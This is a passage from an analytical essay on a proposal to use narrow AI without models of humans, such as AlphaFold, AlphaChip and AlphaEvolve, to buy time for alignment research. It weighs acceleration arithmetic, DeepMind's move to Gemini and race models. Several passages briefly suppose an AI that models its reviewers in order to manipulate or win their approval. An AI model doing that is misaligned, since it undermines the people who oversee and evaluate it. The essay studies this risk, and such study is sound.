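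Ammann's thesis gives another reason, which matters more for the two-step proposal. Dalrymple had hoped for an international agreement to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees until the acute risk period was over. He thought the leading players might accept this if it took less than 15 years and still gave them more than 5 per cent of the value of unrestricted AI. This restricted phase would have relied on proof rather than on keeping the AI ignorant of people. By May 2026 Ammann considered timely agreement less likely, and the programme turned to making society more resilient.

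The programme now focuses on cybersecurity. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects, whose targets include software that contains AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices. Ammann's letter to possible applicants, *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, published in SoTA Letters, described eight-week rounds of work, with an independent team attacking the results of each round. The programme ends in late 2027.

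ARIA's 2024 call had left out verified software because experts already considered it possible and valuable. The programme has since moved to a field where specifications require less knowledge of people, though not because people had failed to write specifications for physical systems. Its original claim about controllers for the physical world remains largely untested.

### Tasks that need no model of people

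Dalrymple and colleagues list several useful systems with fairly simple specifications, including a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens, and a chip that erases its secret keys when someone tampers with it. In each case people make the value judgement beforehand, for example by choosing which pathogens to block, and the machine doesn't have to predict what anyone will think or do.

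Other jobs need facts about human bodies. An AI cannot work out from physics alone whether a molecule is poisonous to people, because that depends on human cells. It could learn enough toxicology to predict this without learning how to persuade a doctor, although the two subjects often appear in the same textbooks.

A grid controller needs a little more, because it has to allow for people's total demand, which a range or a simple curve can represent, and it needs a list of priorities for shortages. Its specification becomes difficult to write when the operators want the controller to handle cases they have not foreseen, such as a heatwave during a rail strike. They can either have the controller predict what they would want, which requires a model of humans, or have it hand control to a person, which may take too long if the grid is failing.

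Dalrymple and colleagues also give household robots and medical advisers as examples, but these are much harder to specify this way. Whether advice is harmful depends on what the listener understands and does next. A fixed list of permitted answers would avoid having to predict this, but it would also remove most of the reason for using AI.

Tamper-proof hardware fits this method best among the candidates for a decisive task. For a brain scanner, the method covers only the accuracy of the scan.

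## AlphaFold, chip design and algorithm search: time bought or capabilities hastened

While researchers work on value alignment, developers who have not accepted the restriction get closer to building dangerous AI. Technical systems can speed up both kinds of work, so the restricted phase helps only if alignment research speeds up enough to finish first.

Suppose that at today's pace the awaited research needs W years and dangerous AI is D years away. Technical systems speed up the research by a factor *a* and the approach of dangerous AI by a factor *b*. The researchers finish in time only if

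W/a < D/b, which is the same as a/b > W/D.

Suppose that, without the system's help, the research would take 20 years (W) and dangerous AI would arrive in 5 (D). Twenty years is modest, given that Bensinger expected to need decades of experience with working AGI. For the research to finish first, the factor by which the system speeds it up (*a*) has to be more than four times the factor by which it speeds up the arrival of dangerous AI (*b*). A system that doubles the speed of both doesn't help, because the research then takes ten years and dangerous AI arrives in two and a half.

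Building the technical system also takes time. If it takes two years, 18 years of research remain to be done in three years, so *a* has to be more than six times *b*. If it takes four years, *a* has to be more than 16 times *b*.

The test is crude, since half a theory of human values might still prevent some mistakes. It also allows *b* to be less than 1, which would happen if a technical system produced something that slowed other developers down.

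### AlphaFold and the speed of a whole field

AlphaFold gives the best available evidence on how large *a* might be. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Finding this shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. AlphaFold predicts the position of every atom heavier than hydrogen from the sequence of amino acids. It compares the sequence with related ones from other organisms, because two positions that tend to change together are often close to each other in the folded protein. In a blind test in 2020, its median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

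Jumper and colleagues trained AlphaFold on protein structures biologists had determined by experiment. They then had it predict the shapes of about 350,000 other sequences, kept the predictions it was most confident about, and trained a new network from scratch on both sets. Training scored each prediction by how far its atoms were from their correct positions. The score didn't depend on a person's approval, so modeling a reviewer would not have helped AlphaFold.

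In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, says he looks for three features in a problem of this kind: an enormous number of possible solutions, enough data or a simulator to learn from, and a clear objective to maximise or minimise. An average protein, for example, could take about 10³⁰⁰ shapes, and the objective might be to minimise its energy. A problem can have all three features without involving people.

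*AlphaFold* (Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, and that over 3 million researchers in more than 190 countries have used them. It estimates that finding the same structures by experiment would have taken hundreds of millions of years. The collection has since grown to over 260 million predictions, according to Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*.

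Biology as a whole has sped up far less. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) compares proteins whose structures biologists already knew with proteins whose first structure came from AlphaFold. Only 8 per cent of the 570,000 well-documented proteins studied had an experimental structure before AlphaFold. Basic research on the newly revealed proteins rose by 15 to 40 per cent relative to the others. Some of that increase may have come from researchers switching from other proteins, so the field's total output could have grown by less.

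Biologists also kept determining structures by experiment at almost the same rate, often starting from an AlphaFold prediction. In the three years after the release, Hill and Stein found no extra early-stage drug research on the newly revealed proteins, though those data are noisy. Hassabis and colleagues cite a more favourable result from the Innovation Growth Lab, which found that researchers who use AlphaFold submit over 40 per cent more novel experimental structures. The lab, whose study DeepMind supported, found only a moderate and mixed effect on applied innovation.

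The gap between a step that became thousands of times faster and a field that became perhaps a quarter faster is what simple arithmetic predicts. If a step makes up a share *p* of the work and AI does it *s* times faster, the whole project speeds up by

a = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s].

Suppose finding the structure is a fifth of a project. Even if AI makes this step instantaneous, the project is only 1.25 times faster. For *a* to reach 4, AI would have to remove three quarters of all the work. AlphaFold hasn't even removed all the work of finding structures. Randolph reports in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that researchers still struggle with proteins that switch between several shapes, although John Moult, who co-founded the blind test, said in 2020 that AlphaFold had "largely solved" structure prediction.

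AlphaFold has almost no direct effect on value alignment, because protein shapes contain very little information about what anyone wants. But as in biology, an AI that solved one technical problem in alignment, such as tracing a single computation through a large network, would leave researchers to do the rest of the work at the old speed.

### Misuse by people

An AI that knows nothing about people is unlikely to manipulate anyone, but people can still use it to do harm. Some biological models learn from DNA much as a language model learns from text. According to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, some developers of these models voluntarily left data on viruses out of training because they worried about what the models might make possible. More than 100 researchers have endorsed a framework that would restrict access to a narrow band of the riskiest biological data and leave most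 of the rest open.

These developers withheld a subject from the training data, which is also the method the two-step proposal relies on. In both cases, if a developer releases a model and the missing data are on the internet, somebody else can train the model on them. Few users need the ability that is lost when data on viruses are withheld. But a developer that leaves out human models loses most of its potential customers, so other companies have a much stronger reason to put them back.

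Scientific systems are also hard to keep to one developer. In May 2026 the open-source tool ESMFold2 produced an atlas of proteins that goes far beyond AlphaFold's, as Callaway and Naddaf (2026) reported in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*. This is good for biology, but if operators were relying on such a system for a decisive task, their technical lead might last only a few years.

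### Chips, arithmetic and training time

Hubinger warned that a science-only system's inventions might make dangerous AI easier to build. Three Google systems have already improved the hardware or software that AI runs on, so they give some idea of the size of *b*.

AlphaChip decides where to put the components of a computer chip. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie et al., 2021) describes the method. The system places one block at a time and is rewarded for finished layouts with short wires and little congestion. It trains on blocks from earlier chips and can produce a layout in under six hours. Google has used it for several generations of its TPUs, the chips it trains its AI on. In 2024 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaChip's layouts for the latest TPU had wires 6.2 per cent shorter than human experts' layouts did, up from 3.2 per cent two chips earlier.

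Other chip designers have disputed how good the method is. *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) found that older techniques and commercial software often did better. Google's researchers replied that this comparison left out the method's training on earlier chips and used much less computing power. Even if Google is right, a chip with wires 6 per cent shorter doesn't train an AI 6 per cent faster, because wire length is only one of many things that affect a chip's speed.

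AlphaTensor searches for faster ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers), the operation on which neural networks spend most of their time. The usual method for multiplying two four-by-four matrices takes 64 multiplications, and a trick that Volker Strassen published in 1969 reduces this to 49. Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (2022), turned the search into a single-player game and adapted AlphaZero to play it. AlphaTensor found a method that takes 47 multiplications, though it works only in arithmetic where every number is 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. The researchers also had it search for methods suited to particular chips, and these multiplied large matrices 10 to 20 per cent faster than the methods in common use.

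AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues introduced in a 2025 paper of the same name, can work on almost any program whose results a computer can score. Google's Gemini language models suggest changes to the program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions are then changed further. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of ordinary numbers with 48 multiplications. It improved the scheduling of jobs in Google's data centres enough to recover 0.7 per cent of the company's computing power. It also made an important part of Gemini's training code 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent.

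| System | Contains a language model? | What it is scored on | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip | No | Wire length, congestion and density | Wires up to 6.2 per cent shorter |
| AlphaTensor | No | Number of multiplications, or speed on a chip | 10 to 20 per cent faster on large matrices |
| AlphaEvolve | Yes | Any automatic test | 1 per cent less training time for Gemini |

These gains are small. If dangerous AI were five years away and its arrival depended entirely on training time, a 1 per cent cut would bring it forward by 18 days, and ten such cuts by about six months. The gains do build on one another, since a better Gemini makes AlphaEvolve better at improving the next Gemini. But a science-only system could not be part of that loop without a language model, and AlphaChip and AlphaTensor each do a single job.

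The greater worry is that all three systems can only solve problems with a score that a computer can calculate. AI development has many such scores, including the length of a wire, the time a program takes and a network's error on text it hasn't seen. Nobody has a score for whether an AI wants what people would want on reflection. Technical AI therefore tends to raise *b* more than *a*, even if its owners don't want to hasten dangerous AI.

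Suppose a computer can score 90 per cent of the work of making AI more capable but only half of the work of aligning it, and AI does that part of each ten times faster. By the formula above, *b* is 5.3 and *a* is 1.8. Alignment research that would have taken 20 years then takes 11, but five years of warning shrink to less than one.

### Faster pretraining in 2026

General models have changed much more quickly than these technical systems. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published the company's internal record of progress in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The figures concern general models trained on human writing, so they are evidence about how far away dangerous AI is (D), but not about what a science-only system would do.

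Pachocki's measure is called log-perplexity, or loss. Raschka (2026) explains how to calculate it in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every possible next word or part of a word. The loss is the average of −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the model gave to the word or part that came next. Lower is better, and a model that was certain and right every time would score zero.

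OpenAI measured its models' loss on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce OpenAI's groundbreaking results in mathematics. Across these three models, the typical value of the probability *q* rose from 37 to 40 and then to 47 per cent. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, where *q* would be about 50 per cent.

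*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's record. Until early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take more than two and a half years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

If dangerous AI had been five years away at the old pace, and everything leading to it had sped up by the same factor, it would now be eight and a half months away. To finish 20 years of research in that time, *a* would have to be more than 28 times *b*.

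The true acceleration is probably smaller. The loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise solving problems, and *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) lists this as one drawback of basing limits on AI on the loss. OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from that later stage. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and is far more capable (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). The slow early trend in the loss therefore understates how fast AI was improving before the acceleration.

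Part of the jump may also come from catching up. In the forum post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) notes that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. When it solved the problem, two years of ordinary human research and a stock of unused computing power took effect within a few months. Such a jump would not continue for long. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve might come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but agrees that it is possible, since OpenAI had only a small sample of unseen code.

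Another result suggests a limit on how much a science-only system could add. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each year's published methods and each year's public data from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs 3.7 times. The balance may differ in the largest models. Much of the work on data consists of collecting and filtering human text, and an AI that knows nothing about people would be bad at telling a clear explanation from a muddled one. It could still design chips and faster methods of arithmetic.

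D is probably shorter than it looked in 2025, whatever the exact rate. A plan that depends on the restricted phase lasting 20 years was already hard to carry out, and the new figures make it even harder.

### Speeding up the research without the danger

Before any of these systems existed, Bostrom proposed in *Existential Risks* (2002) that people should influence the order in which technologies arrive. He called this "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. *Differential Technology Development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) developed the idea. It distinguishes safety technologies, which make a risky technology less likely to go wrong, from defensive technologies, which limit the damage when it does. It also includes substitutes, which provide the same benefits with less risk.

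In the two-step proposal, a safety technology such as a better tool for inspecting networks would raise *a*. Secure software, a defensive technology, could lower *b* a little by making powerful models harder to steal. AlphaFold is a partial substitute for general AI, because a biologist who can look up a protein's shape has one less reason to want it. But AlphaFold can't answer customers or write a company's software, so it reduces the demand for general AI only slightly.

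One objection is that safety research often makes AI more useful. Michael Nielsen argues in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023) that practical alignment work speeds AI up by making systems more attractive to customers, investors and governments. Training on human feedback is the usual example. Researchers worried about safety helped develop it, and it then turned language models into assistants that millions of people wanted to use. Christiano, one of those researchers, defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), arguing that holding it back would have slowed progress for a while and led to a more sudden change later, when people discovered what the models could do.

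A technology's effects are also hard to predict. The sociologist David Collingridge pointed out in 1980 that people can most easily control a technology when it is new, which is also when they know least about its effects. Engineers developed graphics chips to draw video games, and hardly anyone thought of them as a step towards dangerous AI. A policy of speeding up only safe technologies would probably have included them.

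Operators of a science-only system would only have to choose a few tasks, instead of steering all of technology. For each task, they could ask whether a rival who stole the result would reach dangerous AI sooner. The rival would gain a good deal from a tool for laying out chips, but almost nothing from a tamper-evident seal. Brain scanning is harder to judge, because AI developers could also use the neuroscience.

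The table applies the test to four cases, again with W = 20 and D = 5.

| Case | *a* | *b* | Research finishes after | Dangerous AI arrives after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research speeds up by the most that Hill and Stein found | 1.4 | 1 | 14.3 years | 5 years |
| Everything doubles in speed | 2 | 2 | 10 years | 2.5 years |
| Research alone becomes five times faster | 5 | 1 | 4 years | 5 years |
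| Research speeds up as in the first case, and other developers slow down | 1.4 | 0.3 | 14.3 years | 16.7 years |

Only the last two cases pass. The third needs a fivefold gain in a subject where much of the work can't be scored, and AlphaFold brought nothing like that to biology. The fourth needs only the size of gain that biologists may have seen, but it also needs everyone else's work towards dangerous AI to slow to less than 35 per cent of today's pace. If governments and companies had already agreed to slow down, a science-only system could help by designing hardware to check that they were keeping the agreement.

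## Google DeepMind's move from science systems to chat assistants

AlphaZero, AlphaFold and AlphaTensor all came from DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014. Few organisations have done more to show that an AI can excel at technical work while knowing almost nothing about people. By 2026, however, DeepMind's main job was building Gemini, a family of general models trained on enormous amounts of human text, and the chat assistant that runs on them. The two-step proposal needs developers to hold off on building such systems even when rivals don't. DeepMind did not hold off, although it had the money, the skill and a leader who would have preferred to wait.

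### From Go to Gemini

Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010. McDowell (2026) quotes the business plan Hassabis gave investors: "Step one: Solve intelligence. Step two: Use it to solve everything else." So the founders always intended to build general AI, and they most wanted to use it for science. Hassabis said in a Fortune interview, *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026), that he sold the company to Google mostly for Google's computing power.

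For several years DeepMind's game-playing systems needed less and less human knowledge. AlphaGo trained on human games before it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and AlphaZero learned without them. Hassabis told the video journalist Cleo Abram in 2026 that the "Zero" stood for removing all human-made knowledge from the data and the program. He wanted a method that would work on any problem, and was not trying to keep the AI ignorant of the people reviewing it.

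DeepMind also built a chat assistant, Sparrow, trained partly on people's ratings. It described Sparrow in September 2022 but did not release it. OpenAI released ChatGPT two months later. Hassabis told Abram that people who build such systems are so aware of flaws like invented facts that they don't realise others will find the systems useful anyway.

Google hurried to respond, announcing an assistant called Bard in February 2023. An advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. In April Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, merged DeepMind with Google Brain, the company's other large AI group. Pichai and Hassabis told staff in *Google DeepMind* that the new laboratory would build general systems to power Google's next products. The first Gemini models followed in December.

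DeepMind then moved closer to Google's products. In 2025 its technology chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, also became responsible for bringing models into products faster, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025). In August 2026 Hassabis handed Kavukcuoglu the day-to-day management of DeepMind and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. He also planned to spend more time on Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that grew out of AlphaFold. In his farewell note, which Google published with Pichai's as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Hassabis calls DeepMind "the AI engine room of Google".

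### A wish that never became a rule

Hassabis told the Guardian in 2025 that if he'd had his way, he would have left AI in the laboratory for longer and "done more things like AlphaFold". He stood by the remark when Abram read it to him in her interview. Ideally, he said, the best scientists would have worked together on the last stages of AGI, much as physicists do at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and made sure they understood each step. He said this might have taken one or two decades longer, but in the meantime narrow systems like AlphaFold could have produced cures, materials and sources of energy.

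This resembles the two-step proposal, since specialised science systems come first and general AI comes later. But Hassabis wanted the narrow systems for their benefits and did not expect one of them to end the danger from AI. Research on general AI would also have continued throughout, and he described nothing that would have kept models of humans out of it.

DeepMind had no restriction to break, so its history is evidence only of how commercial pressure affects a leader's preference. A rule in the company's charter, or a law that also bound its rivals, might have lasted longer. Several pressures also arrived within months of each other, so nobody can tell which would have been enough by itself to cause the move.

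Hassabis could not easily have made his preference a rule, because Google owned DeepMind. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for more independence, but the talks failed in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. According to *诺奖得主Hassabis，也要走了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, Google refused because AI had become too important to its search and cloud businesses.

Hassabis also saw advantages in the way things turned out. Progress is faster, the public can try systems only three to six months behind those in the laboratories, and millions of users find faults that a company's own testers miss. Losing that public testing is a disadvantage of keeping AI in the laboratory, but it matters less for a system that designs magnets, since the public could do little to test it.

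### A billion users and three million

AlphaFold is probably the most successful scientific AI so far, and more than 3 million researchers have used it. The Gemini app has over 300 times as many users. It gained 350 million in a year and passed 1 billion in October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). Software developers also send requests directly to Google's models, and this traffic reached nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, which in ten minutes is more text than AlphaProof was initially trained on.

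The difference in money is harder to measure, because Alphabet does not report Gemini's finances separately. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) puts Google Cloud's third-quarter revenue at $30.7 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier, and attributes the growth to business demand for AI. Cloud revenue includes ordinary computing and storage, so it overstates what AI brings in. AlphaFold's database, by contrast, is free. Eli Lilly and Novartis paid Isomorphic $82.5 million upfront for its first partnerships with drug companies, announced in January 2024, which is about what Google Cloud takes in every six hours at its 2026 rate.

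The comparison is a little unfair to Isomorphic, which could earn far more if its drugs work. But a new drug takes about ten years to develop, and roughly nine in ten candidates fail. A company that sells assistants can earn money within months and spend it on the next model.

Hassabis also told Fortune that he wanted the assistants to succeed commercially so they could pay for more projects like AlphaFold, which are expensive to build and give away. A developer restricted to AI without models of humans would have to find that money elsewhere, perhaps from a government.

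### Too few chips and too few people

Hassabis told Fortune that even Google did not have enough computing power for two leading AI projects, which was a large part of why it merged the two laboratories. In 2024 Pichai moved the remaining model-building teams into DeepMind to put "compute-intensive model building in one place", according to a note that TipRanks quotes. If one of the world's richest companies had enough computing power for only one such project, a restricted system at the same level would have had to replace Gemini rather than run alongside it.

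Researchers are scarce as well. Noam Shazeer, one of Gemini's leaders, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) also reports that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, was leaving with three colleagues to found Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate research. Dean said that outside a public company, the team could make decisions that were not purely in the company's financial interest.

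Jumper's move is the most relevant to the two-step proposal. He shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for a system with almost no models of humans, then joined a company best known for a chat assistant. Google has also broken up the AlphaFold team, and 新智元 reports that its members moved to Gemini. If the most capable systems contain models of humans, a developer that leaves those models out may struggle to keep even the scientists who care most about science. But people change jobs for many reasons, and Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) mentions employees who said they resigned over a deal with the Pentagon.

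### What human text added

DeepMind's researchers also underestimated how much they could gain from human text. Hassabis told Abram they had thought that handling language, concepts and abstractions would take one to three more breakthroughs. It took only transformers, the network design that Google researchers invented in 2017, and some reinforcement learning. A laboratory that had ruled out human text would have missed this discovery or left others to use it.

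At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, DeepMind scored a total of 28 points. People translated the problems for AlphaProof, which needed days for some of them. In 2025 DeepMind entered a version of Gemini that read the problems and wrote its proofs in English. It scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal, within the contestants' time limit of four and a half hours.

The seven extra points do not measure how much capability is lost by building AI without models of humans, because the two contests had different problems and DeepMind did not disclose how much computing power Gemini used. A year of general progress also accounts for some of the gain. But DeepMind, which had built the best formal prover, got a better result the next year without translating anything into Lean.

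The change also weakened the audit. Lean's kernel had checked AlphaProof's work, whereas human markers graded Gemini's. This did little harm at a contest, because the markers were experts with a marking scheme, but nothing could replace the kernel for checking a proof of 250,000 pages.

### Where customers buy predictions

Some technical AI has stayed narrow, even inside Alphabet. GraphCast, a DeepMind weather model from 2023, learned from about four decades of weather records. Given the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, it predicts the state six hours ahead. It repeats this step to produce a ten-day forecast in less than a minute on one chip. It was more accurate than Europe's leading conventional forecast on about 90 per cent of the measures tested. A wind-farm owner who needs tomorrow's wind speed at a height of 100 metres does not need the model to write text as well.

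Isomorphic has a similar kind of customer. As Hassabis described the work to Abram, its models propose a compound and predict how strongly it will attach to the protein that matters in a disease. They then check it against the roughly 20,000 other proteins in the human body, because a drug that attaches to the wrong one can be toxic. The models change the compound and repeat the process, and chemists test only the final candidates in the lab. In February 2026 Isomorphic had 17 drug programmes but no drug in clinical trials.

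Chip design is a third example, although AlphaChip's main customer is Google. In all these cases, the user can check the product against a measurement.

| System | What the user supplies | What the user gets | How a mistake comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | Measurements of the atmosphere | Wind, temperature and other figures | The weather turns out differently |
| Isomorphic's models | A protein involved in a disease | A candidate drug | A laboratory test fails |
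| AlphaChip | A list of parts and connections | A layout | Engineers measure the wires and delays |
| Gemini app | A question in ordinary language | An answer in ordinary language | Often only if the user notices |

These products show that a company can sell AI that doesn't model humans when the buyers are specialists and experiments can check the results. Several candidates for a decisive task meet both conditions. For example, a government that orders a tamper-evident seal can have a laboratory test whether anyone can open it unnoticed.

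But none of these systems has to be the most capable AI in the world. A weather model can exist alongside Gemini because the two do different jobs. The restricted phase requires much more, because a system without models of humans would have to lead in general scientific ability while the companies that could build something stronger chose not to.

Even weather forecasts create some demand for AI systems that can talk. A farmer deciding whether to cut the hay on Thursday needs to know the chance of rain, which GraphCast can supply. The decision also depends on how long the hay takes to dry, who is free to help and how badly the farm needs the money. The farmer has to weigh those factors unaided or ask a system that can discuss them.

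### A prover that takes questions in English

People increasingly expect to ask computers for things as they would ask a colleague. Kanchwala reports in *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'* that queries in AI Mode, the conversational version of Google's search engine, are about three times as long as ordinary searches. Hassabis told Fortune that he wants to build a "universal assistant", which would recommend things, deal with paperwork and remember a user's conversations as they move from the car to the office. Such an assistant has to model its user in detail.

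Technical systems face the same demand. Suppose an engineer has written a program that controls the two gates of a canal lock. If both open together, water will rush through and may sink a boat. A prover like AlphaProof could settle whether the program can ever open both gates at once, but the engineer would have to write the question in Lean. Very few people can do that, and Mathlib's 700 or so contributors would be a tiny market.

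A language model makes the prover useful to everyone else.

1. The engineer asks in English whether both gates can ever be open together.
2. The language model turns the question and the control program into a formal statement.
3. The prover looks for a proof, and the kernel checks it.
4. The language model explains the result in English.

DeepMind already had most of these parts, since a version of Gemini translated AlphaProof's practice problems. Bad translations did little harm in training, but they could seriously mislead the engineer. The language model might define "open" as fully open. The prover could then correctly prove that the gates are never open together, even if the program sometimes leaves both half open. The engineer would read the reassuring result in English and never see the definition.

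Suppose that 2 per cent of translations have a fault of this kind, and the engineer's company asks 200 questions about its locks. The chance that every answer concerns the right question is less than 2 per cent (0.98²⁰⁰). The language model could catch some of the faults by putting unusual cases to the engineer. A more capable model would generate better cases, so customers who care about safety will want one.

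A simple form would avoid the problem for common questions. The engineer could choose the two gates from a list and enter how far one may open while the other is open. Similarly, a biologist can type a protein's name into AlphaFold's database and get its structure. A form needs no model of humans, but it can handle only the questions its designers expected.

### Whether a front end ends the restriction

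If the prover receives only formal statements, adding a language model gives it no new information about the engineer or people in general. The proposal would also allow a modest translator to be paired with a very strong prover, because it restricts only the most capable systems.

This separation is easy to lose, because the company will collect users' reactions and may be tempted to train the prover to produce proofs that users like. A million thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings contain up to a million bits of information about what pleases people, while a million kernel verdicts contain almost none. The company would have to keep those ratings away from the prover while the restriction lasted, even though using them would improve the product.

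The engineer uses the whole system. The part that can produce convincing text writes everything the engineer reads, so the prover's lack of knowledge about humans offers no protection at step 4. People who can read the formal statement could check it directly, and the operators of a decisive task could hire them and omit the front end. The demand for conversation therefore threatens the task itself less than it threatens the business that might pay for developing the system.

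Language models have also been taking over the prover's job. They did the searching in the famous results of 2026, and the only important part without human models was the proof checker, which cannot discover anything. A powerful prover with a weak translator would keep the restriction on human models, but a powerful language model with a proof checker does not, because the most capable part of the system also contains the most knowledge about people.

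## Restraint when rivals decline it: company pledges and treaty exemptions

In his 2019 reply to Kumar and Garrabrant, Shah described two situations in which developers could feasibly leave human models out, and DeepMind was in neither when ChatGPT came out. The first is very strong global coordination that stops everyone from building the most useful systems. The second is a leap in ability so sudden that one developer, or a few with the same aims, can perform a decisive task before anyone catches up.

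Shah did not expect much from the second. An AI without human models could not predict how society would respond to its actions, so people would have to devise the whole plan and use the AI only for some narrow "superpower", such as a new technology. He thought this would be particularly difficult, though he admitted he was relying on intuition.

### How large a lead has to be

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of how a lead lets a team be more cautious. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where *e* is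 its enmity towards the others. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows how capable the other is, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake by choosing a safety just below s − Δ, and its expected payoff is then about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). It will stay behind only if

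s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which is the same as s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader can therefore set its safety level as high as Δ/e, up to the maximum of 1. If it were any more careful, the follower would gain by cutting corners to overtake it.

We can apply this to human models by measuring capability in months. In this example, a developer could save ten months by dropping every precaution, enmity is 0.5, and leaving out human models delays a developer by two months. The table compares the outcomes when neither developer leaves out human models and when only the leader does.

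| Leader's head start | Risk of disaster if neither leaves them out | Risk of disaster if only the leader does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 80 per cent | 80 per cent, and the rival wins |
| 2 months | 60 per cent | 100 per cent |
| 3 months | 40 per cent | 80 per cent |
| 5 months | 0 | 40 per cent |
| 7 months | 0 | 0 |

The restriction does the most harm when it delays the leading team by exactly the length of its lead, because two equal teams will each drop every precaution to get ahead. If the leader is one month ahead and the restriction delays it by two months, the rival ends up one month ahead and is no more careful than the leader would have been without the restriction.

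The last column excludes any safety the restriction itself adds. With a three-month head start, leaving out human models would have to prevent half of the disasters that haste would otherwise cause just to bring the risk back to 40 per cent. But if both developers accept the restriction, each loses two months, the lead stays at three, and the risk is 40 per cent before counting the restriction's benefit. Shah's first situation has this advantage, while his second requires a lead like the one in the bottom row.

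Two months is probably far too low an estimate of the time lost, given how much DeepMind gained from human text. If the delay were a year, the leader would need a 17-month head start to be fully safe. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says frontier US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

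In the model, a race can also become more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. Take two teams with an enmity of 1, whose capabilities may fall anywhere in a range as wide as the gain from dropping all precautions. The risk of disaster is 50 per cent if nobody knows how capable any team is, and 67 per cent if everybody knows. Halving the enmity lowers these figures to 0 and 42 per cent. Having five teams instead of two raises them to 80 and 83 per cent. Inspectors who check an agreement may reveal who is ahead, so they could make a race more dangerous if the agreement later collapsed. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could lower the risk by building trust, merging or agreeing on common aims.

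The model has one race, one winner and no government that could step in, so these percentages are not forecasts. It does explain why a developer might sincerely want to be careful but refuse to act on that before its rivals do.

### What companies have done alone

No leading company has tried to leave human models out of its best system, so the nearest evidence comes from companies that promised to hold back in other ways. Anthropic made the best-known promise in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards that each level of AI ability would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

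Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that an executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now opens with recommendations for the whole industry, followed by the company's own safety roadmap and rules for regular risk reports.

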